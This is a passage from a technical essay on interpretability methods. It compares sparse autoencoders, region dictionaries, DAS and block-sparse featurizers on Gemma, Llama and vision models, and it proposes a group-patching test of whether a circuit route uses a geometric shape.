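| Property | Gemma: SAE | Gemma: regions | Gemma: DAS | Llama: SAE | Llama: regions | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
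| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer option | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regions beat SAEs on every task. DAS, which searches for a direction by its effect, usually did better still. The benchmark also uses effects to select regions and SAE features, by training a mask to pick the useful ones. When Shafran and colleagues used only the regions' centres in Gemma, the continent score stayed at 86%, but the score for the answer option fell from 80% to 39%. The position of an answer apparently depends on where the activation lies within a region.

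They also steered the models towards a concept by moving an activation part of the way to a region's centre:

new activation = (1 − α) x + α μ

This roughly doubled the median score of SAE steering in Gemma and improved it by about a third in Llama, apart from one layer. Ordinary prompting still worked better. The formula has two drawbacks for patching. At α = 1 it replaces the whole activation, even the parts unrelated to the concept. At smaller values it interpolates in a straight line, so the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday is the same vector of length 0.62 as before.

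Regions do not remove the need for grouping either. Shafran and colleagues compared each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours, and 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour. Emotions, for instance, span several neighbouring regions.

### Blocks of directions

Block-sparse featurizers reconstruct an activation as a sum, as an SAE does, but each term comes from a block of directions instead of a single direction. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups the dictionary's directions into blocks before training, for example three directions per block. The encoder gives each block a vector of coordinates, which may be negative, and the simplest version keeps only the k blocks with the longest vectors. A vector's length shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows where the activation lies on the concept's shape. For the weekday circle,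 every day would have length 1 and only the direction would change.

On synthetic sums of known shapes, a single block explained 93–97% of the variance of the matching shape, compared with about 53% for an SAE. Region dictionaries explained 38%, because they treat each activation as coming from one region, but here several shapes contributed at once. Adding up the regions' contributions raised the figure to 88%. The comparison favours blocks, because the researchers built the data on the same assumption as the block method.

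Fel, Kowal and Byun tested blocks on DINOv3, an image model, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They had no known answer to compare with, so they counted how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because naming one block covers all its directions. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 single features out of 3,000 takes about 239. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, which Fel and colleagues note is perhaps unsurprising for images of a three-dimensional world.

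A better-known case is the curve-detecting neurons in Inception v1. Each responds to a narrow range of orientations, and so do SAE features. One block covered all orientations, and 89% of its variance came from its first three waves, which repeat once, twice and three times in a full turn. This explains why some of the neurons respond again after half a turn.

Fel and colleagues also steered an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, by setting a single block to values that occur on real inputs. A "pretzel" block produced pretzels of many shapes, and other blocks varied hats and cups of coffee. They show the images but do not score them, and they do not report moves of the same length that leave the shape. That comparison matters because a block is a flat space, which includes points off the curve. For example, the vector (−0.223, 0) lies in the plane of the weekday circle but not on the circle.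 A block therefore identifies which directions belong together, but it does not keep a patch on the curve.

For language models, blocks remain unproven. Fel and colleagues suspect that applying them directly to language would not suit the structure of the activations.

### A group patch along one route

Published work contains most parts of a test for whether a particular route uses a shape. The procedure below is a proposal for combining them, and nobody appears to have run all of it.

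1. Find a candidate group from its activity on one set of texts, without looking at its effect on the output. On other texts, check that it reconstructs the shape.
2. Choose the receivers. These can be several later features, or the query or key of one attention head.
3. Change all the features in the group to their values on a counterpart prompt. Hold everything between them and the receivers at its original value, and note the receivers' new values.
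4. Run the original prompt again with the group unchanged. Insert all the receivers' new values together and measure the change in the output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random groups of equal size.
6. Repeat them with moves that keep the arrangement and moves of equal length that break it.

In step 3, the change to the activation is

Δ = Σ_{i in group} (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ

where fᵢ and fᵢ′ are the original and new strengths and dᵢ is the decoder vector. Several studies have made group changes of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues changed sets of features, Engels and colleagues moved the whole weekday circle, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines features with similar functions into one node and transplants whole sub-circuits between inputs. Kamath and colleagues came closest to adding the route when they scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of selected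 heads. What the proposal adds is a move from one point of a shape to another, sent along one route only.

Step 1 requires choosing the group without looking at its effect, which makes the group less likely to contain a dormant route. Step 4 inserts the receivers' values together because the receivers may also form a shape, and patching them one at a time would then recreate the original problem.

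Earlier work has also used random controls, such as the random spaces that Gurnee and colleagues removed. Here, the random group should contain features active on one of the two prompts, because most SAE features are off on any given token and a random group matched only for size might change nothing. The change it makes should also have the same length as Δ, which is 1.56 from Monday to Wednesday.

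For step 6, a researcher could start at Monday and move the activation a distance of 0.87 in two ways. Moving it to Tuesday's point keeps it on the circle. Moving it the same distance straight towards Wednesday puts it at (0.32, 0.54), which is inside the circle, 0.63 from its centre. Wurgaft and colleagues compared curved and straight paths with the same end points, but did not match the distance moved at each step. If the two moves have the same effect, the route may depend only on the angle, as Mistral's answers mostly did.

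Even a difference would show only that the route works better with familiar activations. To test whether the route uses a relation between two values, one can move both. In the simplified version of the line-breaking mechanism, a head compares a character count i with a line width k by computing cos(k − i − 10°). With i = 40 and k = 50, the score is 1. Turning both forward by 30° preserves their difference, so the score stays at 1. Turning the count back by 30° and the width forward by 30° lowers it to 0.5. Each turn moves a point by 0.52, so the size of the patch cannot explain the drop.

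Feng and Steinhardt used the same logic when they swapped binding vectors, but they changed whole activations, so the swaps reached every later component. The proposed test would apply the turns only to the query and key of the head under study, leaving the inputs to all other heads unchanged.
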